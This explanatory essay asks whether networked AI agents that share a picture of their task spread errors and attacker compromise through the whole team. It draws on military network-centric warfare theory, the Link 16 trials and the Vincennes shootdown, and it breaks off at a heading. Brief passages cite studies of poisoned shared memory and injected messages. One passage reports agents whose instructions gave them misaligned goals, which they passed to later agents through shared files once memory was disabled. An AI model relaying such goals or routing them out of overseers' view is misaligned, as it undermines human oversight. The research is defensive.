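# Does shared situational awareness among networked AI agents spread error and compromise through the whole system?

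## Shared awareness in military networks and among AI agents

Shared situational awareness is a group's common understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Military theorists of the 1990s saw it as the purpose of linking forces by computer network. It now also matters in practice for teams of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read messages, use tools and act over several steps. Agents that share what they know can use each other's findings, but they can also adopt each other's errors.

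Suppose six agents are writing a data-analysis program and keep their notes in a shared file. One of them misreads an old document and writes in the file that the program needs version 2 of pandas, a software library, although the customer's computers run version 1. The agent that writes the code follows the note, and so does the agent that tests it, so the tests run on version 2 and pass. The program then fails on the customer's computers, even though every agent after the first worked sensibly from the file.

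Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this situation in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented scenarios. Each read its own sources and a shared store, and all six could retrieve a claim from the round after it entered the store. A separate agent then answered a question using only the store. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, this agent repeated the falsehood in 97 to 99 percent of trials, whether it ran on a small open model or on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The figure measures how readily an agent trusts an uncontested claim when it has no other source to consult, not how often working teams go wrong.

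### Two meanings of situational awareness

The older meaning comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from research on fighter pilots. Mica Endsley defined situational awareness in 1988 as perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a study for the US Air Force, illustrates these three levels with a pilot who sees several aircraft, recognises their arrangement as a known enemy formation, and so expects a particular kind of attack. A novice might see the same aircraft without recognising the formation or expecting the attack.

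Endsley and Jones define a team's shared awareness as the degree to which members have the same picture of the matters that more than one of them needs to know about. This definition requires agreement but not accuracy, so a team can share a wrong picture. In their example, the pilot and weapons officer of an F-15E strike aircraft each know a good deal that the other does not need, but both must know where the target is. If their pictures differ, they may release the weapon at the wrong time. On any such matter, both can be right, only one can be right, they can be wrong in different ways, or they can be wrong in the same way. Endsley and Jones judged the last state the most dangerous, because no disagreement gives either person a reason to check. The crew may keep its wrong picture until something outside intervenes, such as a terrain alarm for a mountain that should not be on their path.

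AI-safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, for instance that it is an AI or that someone is testing it. A model can have this knowledge without knowing what other agents are doing, and six agents can share an identical picture of a task without any notion of what they themselves are. Whether networked agents fail together concerns the human-factors sense of the phrase, which covers the task and the other agents.

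### Network-centric warfare and the common operational picture

In 1996 Admiral William Owens described a "system of systems" that would join sensors, command posts and precision weapons. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka presented network-centric warfare to the public as a distinct concept in a 1998 article in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings*. The 1999 book *Network Centric Warfare*, by Alberts, Garstka and Stein, drew heavily on how commercial firms had used information technology to outdo their competitors. It defined network-centric warfare as a way of operating that gains combat power by networking sensors, decision makers and shooters so that they share awareness, act faster and coordinate partly by themselves. Advocates later condensed the theory into four tenets linking better networks to more effective missions.

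The common operational picture is the information that such a force shares. It covers where friendly, enemy and neutral forces are, what condition they are in and what they may do next, together with terrain and weather. Users see different views of it, with the detail depending on their level of command, and the common source is supposed to keep those views consistent. In 1999 Alberts and his co-authors described this as mostly work in progress. They also pointed out that the picture goes out of date. If position reports arrive at a fixed interval, an aircraft flying at 500 miles per hour can be ten times as far from its last reported position as a tank moving at 50. An entry can therefore become false without anyone having made a mistake, just as a note in a shared file can when the facts change.

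The book foresees software "battlespace agents" that request information, direct sensors, and find and resolve inconsistencies within the common picture. It also predicts a heated debate over how many decisions to hand to them.

How far anyone can trust a shared picture depends on how reports are processed before they enter it. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes the goal as decision makers at every level working from the same verified knowledge. The same chapter, written well before anyone built teams of language models, acknowledges that some sensor information is wrong and some is deliberately misleading. Staff, or preferably software because of its speed, would have to turn the raw reports into something a commander could use.

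Sending someone a report is also not enough to create shared awareness. In *Understanding Information Age Warfare*, Alberts, Garstka and colleagues (2001) place the exchange of information in one domain and awareness in another, the minds of the people involved. Two officers may read the same message and draw different conclusions because their training, language or interests differ. Alberts and colleagues therefore conclude that observers cannot measure shared awareness directly and have to infer it from behaviour and questioning. Researchers on AI agents face much the same difficulty. A log records which text an agent received, but only the agent's later output shows whether it relied on that text.

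### How AI agents come to share a picture

A language model works from the input it is given. One agent influences another through output that becomes part of the other's input, and any channel that allows this counts as a link between them.

The simplest way for agents to share information is by direct message. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each agent's prompt contains the user's question and the answers of the agents linked to it. The agents exchange answers for several rounds before the system combines them into one.

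Other teams of agents never exchange messages. In the experiments of *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), specialist agents share information only through a common memory. A coordinator examines the memory and picks the next specialist, which reads the entries relevant to its job and writes back its results, such as an extracted table or a computed value.

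Agents can also post material without choosing who reads it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies fabricated claims that spread through private messages, agents' own memories, and articles that other agents find by searching a simulated web. Public communities of agents, such as the site Moltbook, already work somewhat like this.

Finally, a coordinator may collect the workers' reports and send them a summary. Each worker then sees only the findings that the summary includes from the others. A worker's mistake spreads only if the coordinator passes it on, but any mistake in the summary reaches every worker at once.

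In real failures, faults tend to spread by several of these routes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the faults in 95 failed runs from where they began to where they showed. The fault stayed within one domain of the system in 10 runs, spanned two in 42, and spanned three or more in 43. Typically, a wrong belief entered an agent's record of the task, the agent sent it to another agent, and an action based on it followed. The median distance from origin to symptom was five recorded hops. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it doesn't show how many faults die out along the way.

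### Chains, stars and meshes

Researchers describe a team of agents as a network of links between them. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. Density is the share of possible links that exist. Six agents form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so they can have at most 15 two-way links.

In a chain, agent A passes its work to B, B to C, and so on to F. In a star, five agents each communicate with a hub but not with one another. In a full mesh, every agent communicates with every other. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares the full mesh with two intermediate shapes, a ring of six agents and the same ring with extra links that give each agent four neighbours.

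| Shape, six agents | Links | Degree | Density | Most links between any two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 1 at each end, 2 for the four between | 0.33 | 5 |
| Star | 5 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 0.33 | 2 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Ring with extra links | 12 | 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Full mesh | 15 | 5 | 1.00 | 1 |

The chain and the star have the same number of links and the same density, but a claim may need five steps to cross the chain and at most two to cross the star, always through the hub. Density alone therefore describes a network poorly. All three basic shapes are in common use. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classed six well-known software frameworks for building agent teams by shape: LangChain and MetaGPT as chains, CrewAI and LangGraph as stars, and AutoGen and CAMEL as meshes.

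Links often run one way, which complicates counting them. Shen and colleagues have each agent speak only after the agents it reads, so even with all 15 links in place, the last of six agents reads five others in a round and the first reads none. Shared files also complicate the count. If all six agents read and write one file, each one's output can reach every other. The team is then a mesh in its possible links, even if a coordinator calls the agents one at a time and the diagram looks like a star. How many of those links carry anything depends on which agents open the file, so Li and colleagues logged every retrieval and counted the agents that had fetched a false entry.

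### Errors, compromised agents and what studies measure

An error is a false claim or wrong output that no one intended. An agent is compromised when it follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Xie and colleagues distinguish the two threats by origin. Errors arise by chance, from randomness in how models generate text, limits on how much an agent can read at once, or hallucination, the fluent invention of facts. An outside adversary, by contrast, chooses both the false claim and the agent that will receive it, and delivers the claim through user prompts, retrieved documents or injected messages. In a star network, a chance error may start with a minor worker agent, whereas an attacker who knows the layout will target the hub.

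Error and compromise spread through the same links. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes poisoned content passing through messages, shared memory and the data that agents hand to tools. It also reports on agents whose instructions induced misaligned goals, which the agents recorded for a later agent to pursue. When researchers switched off the dedicated memory, some of these agents passed the goals on through shared files, a route that an analysis of messages alone would miss.

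A planted falsehood falls between error and compromise. Somebody intended it, but an agent that believes it is still trying to serve its user. In that respect the agent is misinformed rather than compromised. Experiments blur the line further, because researchers who want to study ordinary mistakes usually plant them. Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions; Shen and colleagues changed an agent's prompt so that the agent gave a wrong answer. Planting gives every network the same starting mistake, which makes the comparison fair, but a planted mistake may be more plausible or harder to correct than the ones agents make unaided. Natural mistakes also vary in how soon they cause visible symptoms. In Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* draws on, the median was 5 steps for a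 fabricated fact and 8.5 for a misread observation, though the second figure is based on ten cases.

Studies of spread measure one or more of three outcomes, and a result about one does not apply to the others.

An agent adopts a received claim when it uses the claim as true, and a received instruction when it treats the instruction as its own. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted only if the agent's output asserts it or reaches a conclusion that would not hold without it, so repetition alone is not enough. Code that runs only on version 2 of pandas would count even if it never mentioned the note, but a message that quotes the note in order to reject it would not. Niu and colleagues track whether each agent has not met a claim, has received it, has adopted it, or has explicitly rejected it. They report both the fraction and the number of exposed neighbours that adopt the claim, because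 one can change while the other stays the same. In their experiment, one third of exposed neighbours adopted the claim whatever the network, but the average number of adopters was 0.67 at degree two and 1.67 at degree five. The reproduction number, a term from epidemiology, is the number of further agents that one affected agent affects early on.

A flipped answer is a change in what the whole group finally delivers. Whether adoption leads to a flip depends on how the group decides. Under a majority vote one mistaken agent in six changes nothing unless the others were already split, but if the last agent's answer stands for the group, its mistake alone is enough. Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that their six agents had answered correctly, forced one agent into error, and checked whether the final answer turned wrong. They then ran the reverse test on 500 questions that the group had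 got wrong, giving one agent the right answer. Their summary index needs some care. It averages the flips over all agents after dividing each by the square root of that agent's degree:

index = (1/N) × Σ (flipᵢ / √degreeᵢ)

Here N is the number of agents, and flipᵢ is 1 if changing agent i's output changes whether the final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. If every agent's mistake flipped the answer, a full mesh of six would score 0.45 and a chain 0.80. The index therefore gives dense networks lower scores for the same flips, so it is not the share of answers that flip.

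Task performance is how well the group does its work overall, for example the percentage of questions it answers correctly when nobody has planted anything. It reflects both the benefit and the harm of sharing. Li and colleagues include a baseline in which agents keep every claim to themselves. No claim, true or false, enters the shared store, so an agent that depends on the store has nothing to work from.

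## The case that sharing information makes a group more effective

Advocates of network-centric warfare argued that a well-linked force would beat a poorly linked one with the same people and equipment. Their best evidence came from US Air Force exercises in the 1990s, in which fighters with a data link shot down about 2.6 times as many opponents per aircraft lost as fighters with only radios. That ratio comes from human pilots and does not transfer to AI agents, but the advocates' reasoning applies to any group that pools what its members know.

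### The four tenets

The theory comes down to four claims, each leading to the next. The Office of Force Transformation, the Pentagon office that promoted the theory, set them out in a 2004 brochure in roughly these terms:

1. A force with robust network links shares information better.
2. Sharing raises the quality of the information and gives members a shared awareness of the situation.
3. Shared awareness lets members collaborate and synchronize themselves, speeds up command and makes operations easier to sustain.
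4. All this makes missions much more effective.

Self-synchronization means that units coordinate without waiting for orders from the chain of command. In their 1999 book, Alberts and colleagues wrote that it requires two or more well-linked units, shared awareness, rules describing the outcome wanted in each situation, and a way for one unit to help another. In their example, a tank crew that needs fuel normally radios a request and spends time explaining its location. If the supply unit can see every tank's fuel and ammunition levels, and has agreed rules for responding to them, it can send a truck before anyone asks.

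The tenets depend to different degrees on the shared information being true. Better links increase sharing whether or not the information is true, since a false fuel reading travels as fast as a correct one. The tenet that sharing improves the quality of information holds only if most reports are right, or if members can see where reports conflict and work out which to believe.

Self-synchronization can work smoothly whenever units agree on the information they share, but it is useful only if that information is accurate. If a faulty sensor shows a full tank as empty, the truck will follow the rules and promptly go to the wrong place. Under the older arrangement, the crew would never have asked for fuel, so the faulty reading would have done no harm. Better coordination also improves the mission only if the units are doing the right things. Alberts and his co-authors conceded that speed of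 command is sometimes irrelevant or even harmful.

The Pentagon later expanded the tenets into a formal framework with measures for each step. Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2005) applied it to air combat in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study*. Every connection in the framework is positive, so more networking leads to more sharing, better information leads to better awareness, and so on up to the result of the mission. The framework can represent a force that does badly because its information is poor, but it has no connection through which more sharing makes the information worse.

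### The Link 16 trials

Link 16 is a radio data network that shows each pilot the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft on a cockpit display. In the mid-1990s, at Congress's request, the US Air Force compared F-15 fighters that had Link 16 and voice radio with F-15s that had voice radio alone. The comparison drew on more than 12,000 training sorties by day and night, in simulated fights of up to 8 aircraft against 16. In both conditions, an AWACS aircraft, which carries a long-range radar, directed the F-15s (the Blue side), and the opposing side (Red) had only voice radio.

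RAND and the 2001 book by Alberts and colleagues give the same results:

| | Red losses per Blue loss, voice only | Red losses per Blue loss, voice and Link 16 | Blue losses per 100 Red losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | fell from 32 to 12 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | fell from 28 to 11 |

Much of the advantage comes from how little a voice channel can carry. Only one person can speak at a time, and even with a spoken code, pilots and controllers get through about three aircraft positions in ten seconds. Each listener has to turn the words into a three-dimensional picture while the next report is arriving. RAND's analysts treated any position more than ten seconds old as useless, because a jet will have moved too far. A Link 16 network can carry up to 128 aircraft positions a second, and everyone on the network receives every transmission.

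Pilots told RAND that they used the time saved to fight differently. In the usual Air Force practice, the flight leaders attack while their wingmen, who make up half the fighters, patrol defensively. With Link 16 the wingmen could attack too, because an unseen opponent was less likely to surprise the formation. Pilots could also fit in more engagements before running low on fuel, and could turn toward an enemy before their own radar had detected it. Sometimes one fighter chased an opponent toward other friendly fighters waiting with their radars off.

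So the two Blue forces differed in tactics as well as equipment. The advocates can fairly reply that the theory predicts new tactics when a force gets better links. The combined effect is what matters to anyone deciding whether to buy Link 16. But the trials can't show how much of the gain came from the shared picture and how much from changes such as doubling the number of fighters on the attack. RAND's analysts recommended further work to separate the network's effect from that of changed tactics and procedures.

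There is also little evidence for the steps between sharing information and fighting more effectively. The Air Force recorded who had the link and who shot down whom, but not what the pilots understood or how they decided. In 2001 Alberts and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had measured the change in awareness, which they inferred from anecdotal signs such as less talk on the radio and pilots supporting one another's manoeuvres without discussion.

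RAND's analysts filled the gap with formal interviews of two pilots and conversations with four more. They scored the quality of decisions at 0.2 for the voice-only force and 1.0 for the linked one. They based these scores on their judgement of whether each force's picture was good enough to support the new tactics, not on data about actual decisions. The report describes its findings as consistent with the tenets but "not fully conclusive". The study was also not entirely independent, because John Garstka, who had helped to write both the 1999 and the 2001 books, monitored it for the Pentagon, and one of RAND's four authors had also worked on the 2001 book.

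The way RAND scored information matters more than any of this for the spread of error. An aircraft scored 1 if a pilot had correctly identified it as friend, enemy or neutral, and 0 if the pilot had identified it wrongly or it was marked "unknown". Telling the whole formation that a friendly aircraft is hostile therefore scores the same as telling it nothing, although the false report could get someone killed. The analysts noticed a similar weakness in the framework's measure of how well a force can share information, and suggested that it should account for whether the information is correct. The trials are good evidence that a force gains when mostly sound information arrives faster and reaches more people, but they provide little evidence about what happens when its network carries a convincing falsehood.

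Alberts and colleagues include one case in which a shared picture helped a pilot catch a mistake. An F-15 pilot accidentally locked a radar onto a member of the same flight. The display drew a line from the fighter to its target, and the line ended at a friendly aircraft. According to the Air Force report they quote, the pilot quickly recognised the error. The correction worked because the display also held independent information, the friendly aircraft's own report of its position, which contradicted the false target.

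### Evidence from other exercises

Garstka described another air-combat comparison in *Network-Centric Warfare Offers Warfighting Advantage*, an article for AFCEA, an association of military communications specialists. Britain's Royal Air Force flew Tornado fighters against American F-15Cs in a training exercise over Nevada. Previously, the best British pilots had at most drawn against the F-15C. After 29 Squadron received Link 16, it shot down about four F-15Cs for every Tornado it lost, while the American pilots had only voice radio. The result is striking because the weaker aircraft won, but the squadron was also using new tactics, and Garstka doesn't say how many engagements there were.

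On the ground, the US Army tested a battalion task force with digital communications in 1994, expecting it to be deadlier, faster and harder to destroy. Those gains took longer to appear, and Alberts and colleagues called a larger experiment at the National Training Center in California in 1997 "less than conclusive". The Army blamed weak communications, immature equipment, too little training and too many new devices introduced at once.

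An exercise in April 2001 went much better. During a night attack, a radar aircraft detected a column of enemy armour and a drone identified it as hostile. The shared ground picture placed the column about ten miles from the defending brigade. The brigade commander consulted the division commander and gave the target to aircraft that could share targeting data with one another and see where friendly ground troops were. The AFCEA article quotes an assessment that the first wave of F-16s left two battalions unable to fight. The organisers then had to restart that phase so that the ground troops could get their planned training.

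By 2001 the Army had better equipment, more practice and new procedures, and the F-16s carried modern targeting pods. The exercise is therefore better evidence for the network combined with these changes than for the network alone. The advocates would accept this, since they argued repeatedly that technology helps only when organisation and doctrine change with it. In 1999 Alberts and colleagues illustrated this with an analysis of attacks on enemy air-defence sites. With the existing arrangements, American forces destroyed almost none of the sites. They did better with networked sensors and weapons, and destroyed nearly all of the sites when they also added ground-launched missiles and changed organisation and doctrine to suit.

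### Why more reports should outvote a mistake

The night attack also illustrates why sharing might make a group more accurate as well as faster. The radar aircraft's report could have been wrong, but the drone checked the same column with a different sensor. A simple statistical argument, usually credited to the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet, shows how much such checks can improve accuracy.

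Suppose that several observers each report whether an aircraft is hostile. Each is right with probability p, their mistakes are independent, and the group goes with the majority. For an odd number n of reports, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n reports are right. Take p = 0.65. With three reports, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.65³ = 0.275, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 0.444. The total is about 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a single report. With seventeen reports it reaches 0.90, although no individual observer has improved.

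The same calculation applies when one member is certain to be wrong, perhaps because of a broken sensor, but a correct majority then has to come entirely from the others.

| Reports | Majority right, every member at p = 0.65 | Majority right, one member certain to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 17 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

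One faulty member in a group of three makes the group less accurate than a single sound observer. In a group of seven, one faulty member leaves the group about as accurate as that observer. In a group of seventeen, it lowers accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.84, which is still far better than a single sound observer. Each additional independent report reduces the effect of any one mistake, and this is the best reason to expect a wider network to correct a mistaken member instead of following it.

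The argument fails if each report is more likely to be wrong than right, because adding reports then makes the group less accurate. If each report is right with probability 0.4, the majority of three reports is right with probability 0.35, and the majority of seventeen with probability 0.20. The argument also assumes that mistakes are independent, but agents that run the same model or read the same source may well make the same ones.

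The benefit of sharing also depends on the number of observers, which can be much smaller than the number of people who receive the information. In the four-against-four fight that RAND modelled, the AWACS aircraft and two of the Blue fighters had radar contact with Red 1 and Red 2, but only the AWACS aircraft could see Red 3 and Red 4. Link 16 showed all four Red aircraft to every Blue pilot, and they would look equally well established on the display. If each sensor identified aircraft correctly with probability 0.65 and the force went with the majority, it would be right about Red 1 with probability 0.72 but about Red 3 with only 0.65, however many pilots saw Red 3 on their displays.

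The same is true of the six agents writing a data-analysis program. Only one of them had read the old document, and the other five read its note about version 2 of pandas. If two more agents had read the customer's requirements for themselves and recorded what they found, the team could have followed the majority. Sharing would then have helped correct the mistake, provided that the team compared the three entries before anyone wrote code.

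### The advocates on error and attack

The advocates acknowledged the risks. In a chapter on "myths" about network-centric warfare in their 1999 book, Alberts and colleagues considered whether the approach would make American forces more vulnerable. They replied that the forces were already "far too vulnerable for comfort" and that they could not promise an improvement: "The truth is that nobody knows." They named three dangers: deliberate attacks on information, software faults such as the year-2000 bug, and breakdowns caused by complexity. They recommended testing proposed systems rigorously, including by attacking their information, and keeping these weaknesses in mind while building the network. They expected that the network the Pentagon was then planning would remain vulnerable in places.

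This is a sensible programme, but it leaves the central question open. According to the tenets, more sharing produces better information, though their proponents admit that they do not know how the resulting systems will hold up when someone tampers with that information. A test under attack would have to measure how far a false report travels and how many people act on it. The Link 16 kill ratios are precise, but they do not measure either of these.

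Elsewhere, the book rejects the idea that more is always better. More information, more connections and more freedom for individual units may each help up to a point, then make no difference, and eventually do harm. The book calls for experiments to measure how these effects change, so that commanders would know when the approach works. This position is more careful than that of the Office of Force Transformation's brochure, which states flatly that networked forces outfight others, "everything else being equal".

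Alberts and colleagues also saw that a networked force might react disproportionately to a small change in conditions. They described the existing style of command as limiting mistakes by restricting initiative and sometimes slowing operations. A force that moves faster and gives its units more freedom loses some of that protection. They considered reducing this risk a central task of command, and thought commanders might sometimes turn such instability against an enemy, though they did not explain how.

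They still defended sharing, arguing that even when information is far from perfect, a force is better off with a common understanding of what it knows and does not know than with units operating in "isolated ignorance". This argument is persuasive as long as the shared picture shows its gaps. A display that marks Red 3 as seen by one sensor, or a file that marks the pandas note as one agent's reading of an old document, gives others a reason to check. If the picture presents every entry as equally certain, others lose that warning.

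The advocates also saw a place for automated tools, but denied that they wanted the network to run the battle. One system they admired, the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, combines data from the radars of several ships and aircraft so that one ship can fire at a missile that another has detected. In one mode, a commander decides which weapon to use against which target. Because the commander may have only seconds to make many such decisions, the Navy added a second mode in which software assigns the weapons. In that mode, the sensors and software that combine the radar data have to catch any false track, since the commander may have no time to question it.

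## The case that a shared picture also spreads failure

The tenets of network-centric warfare say what links do for a force, but not what happens when the reports that the links carry are false. Critics have attacked the theory at this point. Put together from several of them, the argument runs:

1. Links carry false reports as quickly and as widely as true ones.
2. People who act on one common picture will all act wrongly when it is wrong, whereas people with separate pictures would probably make different mistakes, and some would make none.
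3. So a closely linked force is more likely to fail as a whole.

The conclusion follows only if corrections travel more slowly than errors, or at least arrive too late, a premise critics seldom state. The same links can carry a correction, and if it arrives before anyone has acted on the false report, the report does no harm.

Suppose a message takes one minute to reach every unit in a force, and someone needs thirty minutes to notice that a report is false. The correction then follows the report by thirty minutes, so every unit believes the false report for thirty minutes. The same would be true if each message took twenty minutes to arrive, so faster links alone don't lengthen the period of error. The harm depends on whether units act within those thirty minutes, and according to the theory, they will act sooner.

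Corrections often do lag, because someone has to have information that contradicts the report, notice the conflict, decide to speak up and be believed. A network usually speeds up only the sending of the correction, though it sometimes also helps people notice the conflict, as it did for the F-15 pilot whose display showed that his radar had locked onto a friendly aircraft. The missing premise therefore holds only for some networks and situations.

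### Mukunda and Troy on the financial crisis

The most developed version of the critics' case is Mukunda and Troy's *Caught in the Net* (2009), which asks what the 2008 financial crisis implied for a theory modelled partly on business. The paper begins with how a military force reshapes itself to exploit a network. An ordinary unit carries back-ups and can handle a range of tasks, because its commander doesn't know what it will face. The theory's keenest advocates wanted smaller units that would each do one thing very well and rely on the network for the rest.

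Mukunda and Troy compare this specialisation to leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. A bank that borrows $12 for every dollar of its own has $13 invested, and a fall of about 7.7 percent in the value of its investments wipes out its own money. If it borrows $40 for every dollar, it earns far more in good times, but a fall of about 2.4 percent is enough. A specialised unit likewise outperforms a general one as long as planners have foreseen the right tasks, but it can do little else when they haven't. Both also depend on a network, the bank on lenders who take on part of its risk and the unit on other units that do what it no longer can.

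Their main example is the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, which cost Reserve Primary, a money market fund, $785 million. Investors had regarded such funds as almost risk-free, and banks relied on them for day-to-day credit. American money market funds held $3.58 trillion at the time. Investors were shocked that any of these funds could lose so much, and they withdrew their money en masse. Within a week, banks' access to credit had shrunk by about $1 trillion, more than a thousand times the original loss. Only massive government intervention prevented further collapses. To predict this, an analyst would have had to know how exposed Reserve Primary was, that its loss would start a panic, and how large the panic would be.

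This is a true cascade, but it spread loss and fear rather than false information, since the news about Reserve Primary was correct. The nearest military equivalent is a specialised unit that fails and leaves the units relying on it exposed, which can happen even when every unit's picture is accurate.

The credit ratings in the same article are a closer match for a false shared picture. Banks pooled risky mortgages into securities, and the rating agencies gave many of these their top grade, AAA. Other institutions bought the securities and cited the grade as proof that they were taking little risk. Mukunda and Troy say buyers could have discovered the real danger, but many treated the rating as if it were the risk itself. They expect commanders to make the same mistake with a digital map. Anyone can see that a model tank on a sand table leaves a lot out, but nothing about a detailed icon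 backed by a computer model reminds people that its designers decided years earlier which information to discard.

Simulated battles raise a similar worry, and banking offers a comparison. Banks measured their exposure with a model called Value at Risk, which assumed that market movements follow a bell curve and resemble those of the past. Very large swings happen more often than the bell curve predicts, so the model worked on most days but failed in the crisis. Traders at Goldman Sachs may have got an early warning from it, but they had combined it with other models and their own judgement.

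Mukunda and Troy did not want the Pentagon to abandon the network, which they considered inevitable. They asked for open debate with less heated rhetoric on both sides, training that covers the conditions in which the network fails, and considerable humility from its designers and users. Designers, they wrote, should discuss error rates and delays as prominently as transmission speeds. This advice is practical because pilots who know that one identification in twenty is wrong can expect about ten false labels on a display of 200 aircraft.

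They also predicted that there would be many operational pictures, each with its own strengths and limitations, instead of a single common one. Having several pictures gives people a chance to notice conflicts between them, but only if the pictures draw on different sources.

### What other military critics add

In a 1999 critique published by the U.S. Naval Institute, Thomas Barnett of the Naval War College discussed how commanders use the time a network saves. He described a force that sends signals to an opponent whose communications it has just disrupted. The opponent misses them, but the force interprets the silence as intentional and responds with more signals, which the opponent also misses. Before long, the force is reacting mostly to itself. Everyone on the network may then share the same wrong belief about the enemy, even though no false report has entered it. Barnett wanted commanders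 to spend the saved time thinking, which in the example above means waiting longer before they act on the report.

He also called the common picture "neither shared nor real". He argued that senior commanders would own it and that their staffs might end up defending it as an expression of the commander's intent. If he is right, a junior officer who sees something different will have trouble getting it into the picture. Barnett had little evidence, since he was writing about systems that hardly existed, but one of the accidents below fits his account of misread silence well.

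Armed Forces Journal's *The NCW illusion* (2007) discusses the consequences of errors more than how they spread. It criticizes the belief that a networked force can calculate its needs so precisely that it can do without reserves and spare supplies. A commander with no reserves has few ways to recover from a surprise. The article gives the example of Alfred von Schlieffen, who rejected reserves behind the front line in his 1905 German war plan. That left the army struggling to meet unexpected changes in August 1914. The article also argues that network-centric warfare had proved itself only against weak and passive opponents, the Taliban regime and the Iraqi army. These opponents probably also put little convincing false information into the network.

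Lexington Institute's *The Hidden Dangers Of Networked Warfare* warns that once vehicles can get data from elsewhere, it becomes tempting to save money by removing their own sensors. A vehicle without those sensors may be unable to defend itself if it loses its connection. Even while connected, it would have no readings of its own to check a false report against.

Wells (2003), in *Managing the Double Edge Sword of Network-Centric Warfare*, describes how American radars in the 1999 Kosovo conflict could locate an enemy artillery battery and send its coordinates to the air operations centre in two minutes. Attacking it took another three hours, because staff had to confirm that the target was hostile and that no civilians were nearby. By then the battery had time to move. Wells, a Marine Corps major, attributed the delay partly to a lack of trust in the network and recommended more practice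 with it. But the delay also shows how much longer it can take to check a report than to send one, in this case about ninety times as long. The staff in Kosovo could wait for the check, even if they missed the target as a result, but a ship's crew who believe they are under attack may have only minutes.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off towards it from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship launched its missiles about seven minutes after first detecting the airliner on radar.

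The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the false identification to one console. Aircraft carry transponders, which reply to a radio query with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds his equipment kept monitoring the area around the airfield. It picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and the operator announced an F-14. The ship's main computer recorded only one code for the airliner, the one that the control tower had assigned to it.

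The label spread quickly by voice. Many of the crew heard it on the internal circuits, someone attached it to the aircraft's symbol on a large display, and an officer reported an approaching F-14 to the task force commander. The commander, who had no time to verify the identification, agreed that Vincennes could fire if the aircraft ignored a warning. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to show that he had heard.

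In the last half minute or so before the decision to fire, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing through 12,000 feet. Three others supported him, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, doubted that they had reached this conclusion independently. If they hadn't, their four reports were little more evidence than one. The captain's air-defence adviser could have read the true altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the report without looking and told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt them".

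Vincennes repeatedly broadcast warnings to the airliner, and the captain cited its silence as one reason he thought it was hostile. The inquiry concluded that the airliner's pilot was probably not monitoring the distress frequency. This is close to the loop that Barnett described eleven years later.

So the error began with one operator's equipment and became dangerous because people shared it. The automatic data link, however, remained correct, and Vincennes was using it to send other ships the airliner's true, rising altitude while its own crew reported a descent. The inquiry suggested that a captain who had relied solely on the computer's data might not have fired. People passed on the conclusion "F-14" by voice, without the single doubtful reading behind it. Half an hour after the missiles struck, the task force was still reporting the destruction of an F-14.

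A correction can fail to spread, as happened on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away. Two of its crew judged the aircraft to be a regular civilian flight and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The frigate's captain decided the aircraft was no threat. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the US Navy's director of history, he recognised it as an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture. Partly for this reason, the correct judgement never left Sides, though the false label had reached the ship within about a minute.

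Cox also explains the reported descent in a way that puts more blame on the network. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The linked computers then switched the airliner to 4131, the number Sides was using, and 4474 passed to a US Navy jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. Cox writes that the captain asked about 4474 and was given accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry concluded that the link had not confused the two tracks, because no other aircraft carried the number 4131. That finding doesn't rule out that somebody used the old number. The inquiry's timeline records an aircraft numbered 4474 at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that Vincennes later reported for its target, while the airliner was flying at about 385. The close match is suggestive, but the inquiry had other explanations, including misread figures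 and stress.

### The Black Hawk shootdown, 1994

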